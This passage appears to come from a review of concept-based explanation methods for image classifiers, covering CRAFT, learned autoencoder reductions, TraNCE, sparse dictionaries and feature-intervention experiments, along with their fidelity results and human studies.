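The husky and wolf images were used to test whether people could discover a bias in the network. By the last session, participants with CRAFT correctly predicted the network's output 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. On the leaf images, CRAFT had only a tiny advantage over the plain gradient. On the fox images, where the aim was to understand the network's failures, no method helped, and CRAFT made people's predictions worse.

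### Reductions learned by another network

PCA and NMF combine channels with fixed weights. A neural network can also learn the combination, and it can optimise for the label's score at the same time. Qi and colleagues did this with their sparse reconstruction autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Theirs reduces 4,096 activations to 800, then 100, then five features E₁, …, E₅, and trains separately for each label. Leaving out the usual penalties on large weights, it minimises

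(1/M) Σ (v · E − y)² + β (1/4096) Σⱼ log(1 + q Qⱼ) + η · (average squared cosine between features)

M is the number of training images, y is the label's original score, v contains one weight per feature, and Qⱼ is the average squared error in rebuilding activation j.

The first term keeps the explanation faithful, but a single feature equal to y would satisfy it perfectly and explain nothing. The second term therefore makes the features reconstruct some of the activations. The logarithm limits the penalty for poorly reconstructing an activation that has nothing to do with the label. With q = 1, the penalty is 2.3 for an error of 9 and only 4.6 for an error of 99. The last term discourages features that duplicate one another.

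The five features reproduced the label's score with an average error of 0.17, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50. On 30 of the species, a lasso that selected an average of 232 of the 4,096 activations had an error of 1.03. The five learned combinations were therefore more accurate than hundreds of single activations, but they could also use nonlinear functions, while the lasso could only take a weighted sum of the activations it selected.

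Another test kept only the highlighted parts of each image. The network classified 84% of these images correctly when the five features' maps determined what to keep, and 67% when a single map for the label did. It classified 88% of the whole images correctly. Part of the improvement with five maps may come from showing more of the image, since they may cover more of the bird than one map does.

The same research group later reported its human studies in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). When non-experts had to distinguish five similar kinds of seagull, seeing the features raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. The features didn't improve accuracy with four kinds of breast cancer cell, because people quickly learned to do almost as well as the network on their own. Both studies measured how well people classified the images, not how well they understood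 the network. In many of its studies, the group found that simple heat maps increased people's trust without making them better at predicting the network's output, and sometimes made them worse.

Learned features can also bring back the problem that combining was meant to solve. Suppose three images of a class contain feature A, the other three contain feature B, and either feature is enough to predict the label. One learned feature meaning "A or B" predicts the label perfectly and violates none of the terms above. This happened with downy woodpeckers. Only the males have a red patch on the head, and the autoencoder merged the patch with something else, so the same feature highlighted the patch on males and a different area on females.

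### Whether linear combinations are too weak

Akpudo and colleagues argue that PCA and NMF oversimplify because they assume that activations are weighted sums of directions. Their method, TraNCE, uses a variational autoencoder, which describes each input by a range of likely codes instead of a single one. For ResNet-50, it reduces 2,048 channels to 1,024, then 512, then 32 concepts, and reverses these steps to rebuild the activations. Their objection to linear methods is plausible, since estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest that activations lie on a curved surface.

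The results give it little support. Fidelity here measures how closely the output from the rebuilt activations matches the original output. These are averages over four classes, with 32 concepts for each method:

| Fidelity | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| ICE with NMF | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| ICE with PCA | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| CRAFT | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| TraNCE | 98.2% | 98.3% |

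CRAFT, which is linear, does as well as TraNCE. It also beats ICE with NMF by about three points, although both use the same kind of factorisation, so what is factorised seems to matter more than whether the method is linear. The wider comparison in *TraNCE* looks unreliable in places, because ACE and SHAP have identical figures for three of the four classes on ResNet-50 although they work in completely different ways.

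Akpudo and colleagues prefer a score that averages fidelity and coherence, a measure of how consistently the two sets of outputs vary together. Coherence was at least 98% for every concept method, so it barely distinguishes between them. The combined score also doesn't detect duplicates. By their criterion, only 15 to 21 of the 32 concepts for ResNet-50 were clearly distinct, depending on the class. The others were duplicated, ambiguous or complex.

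TraNCE's nonlinear reconstruction is also harder to interpret. A linear method needs 32 × 2,048 = 65,536 weights to turn concepts back into activations, while TraNCE's layers need about 2.6 million. With a nonlinear reconstruction, the effect of one concept on the rebuilt activations generally depends on the others, so the label's score no longer divides neatly into one contribution per concept.

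### More features, with few active at once

Sparse autoencoders take the opposite approach to the number of features. They replace a layer's activations a with a longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any one image:

a ≈ z D, with at most K non-zero entries in z

The dictionary D has one direction per feature. With 2,048 channels, 16,384 features and K = 32, for example, an explanation has to mention at most 32 features, but someone has to work out the meaning of all 16,384. A larger dictionary is useful because a layer may represent more features than it has channels, as long as only a few of them occur together. PCA can't find them all, because its directions must be at right angles to one another and 2,048 channels allow only 2,048 such directions.

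Fel, Béthune and colleagues used NMF instead of a sparse autoencoder to learn a dictionary of 10,000 directions from ResNet-50, about five times the number of channels. They trained it on 1.2 million images, treating each of the 49 positions in an image as a separate example, which gave about 58 million examples. The network kept more than 99% of its predictions when it used activations rebuilt from the dictionary.

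They considered it impractical to examine all 10,000 features by hand, so they grouped the features into 150 clusters and looked closely at 30. At one minute per feature, inspecting them all would take about 167 hours. The dictionary has 20 million weights and describes only one layer of one network.

Methods such as ICE and CRAFT also need 10,000 directions to explain every label, with ten for each of 1,000 classes, but explaining one prediction takes only the ten for its class. Both approaches reduce the number of features per explanation, but the dictionary requires extra work beforehand. That work can be worthwhile for a network that people will examine many times, but it is hard to call a larger dictionary a reduction when explaining a single image.

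Reading only the most important active features may not be enough either. Fel, Béthune and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average absolute contribution to a label's score, and its complexity by how late in the network a simple linear readout could detect it. Complex features, such as whiskers and insect legs, tended to be less important than simple ones, such as grass and sky. But gradually removing the most complex features noticeably reduced performance. The researchers call these "support features" because they matter a lot as a group, even though each contributes little. A list of the top ten features would leave most of them out. Complex features also varied more when the image contained random noise, so attributions to them are likely to be less stable.

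### Changing a feature to find out what it means

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, but these images often have several things in common. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give the example of a feature that responds to birds with pale tails. It might stand for the colour, the pose of the tail or the fact that the bird is flying. Their method changes the feature and turns the result back into an image. In a patch with activations h, where feature k has strength zₖ and direction dₖ, the new activations are

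h′ = h + (γ − 1) zₖ dₖ

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate network then decodes the activations into an image. The rest of h stays the same, so the autoencoder's errors in rebuilding the other features don't affect the image. Strengthening the feature in the example made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help on 1,000 features from each dictionary, using two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Their judge was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which had to predict which of two similar images activated a feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3:

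| Evidence given to the judge | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A description in words | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Images with high activation, and changed images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding images with low activation, which take almost no effort to collect, helped more than adding the changed ones. The changed images still improved the result in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset when the judge already had both other kinds. The exception was ImageNet on DINOv3.

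Gu and colleagues also fed the changed images back into the network. If the images showed a feature correctly, strengthening that feature should produce an image that activates it more. The activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches, compared with 87.0% for features that summarise the whole image. However, they changed the whole-image features indirectly, by adjusting many patch features together, and needed more than 32 patch features to control one whole-image feature more selectively than a plain gradient did. A single entry in a short explanation can therefore depend on dozens of features one layer earlier.
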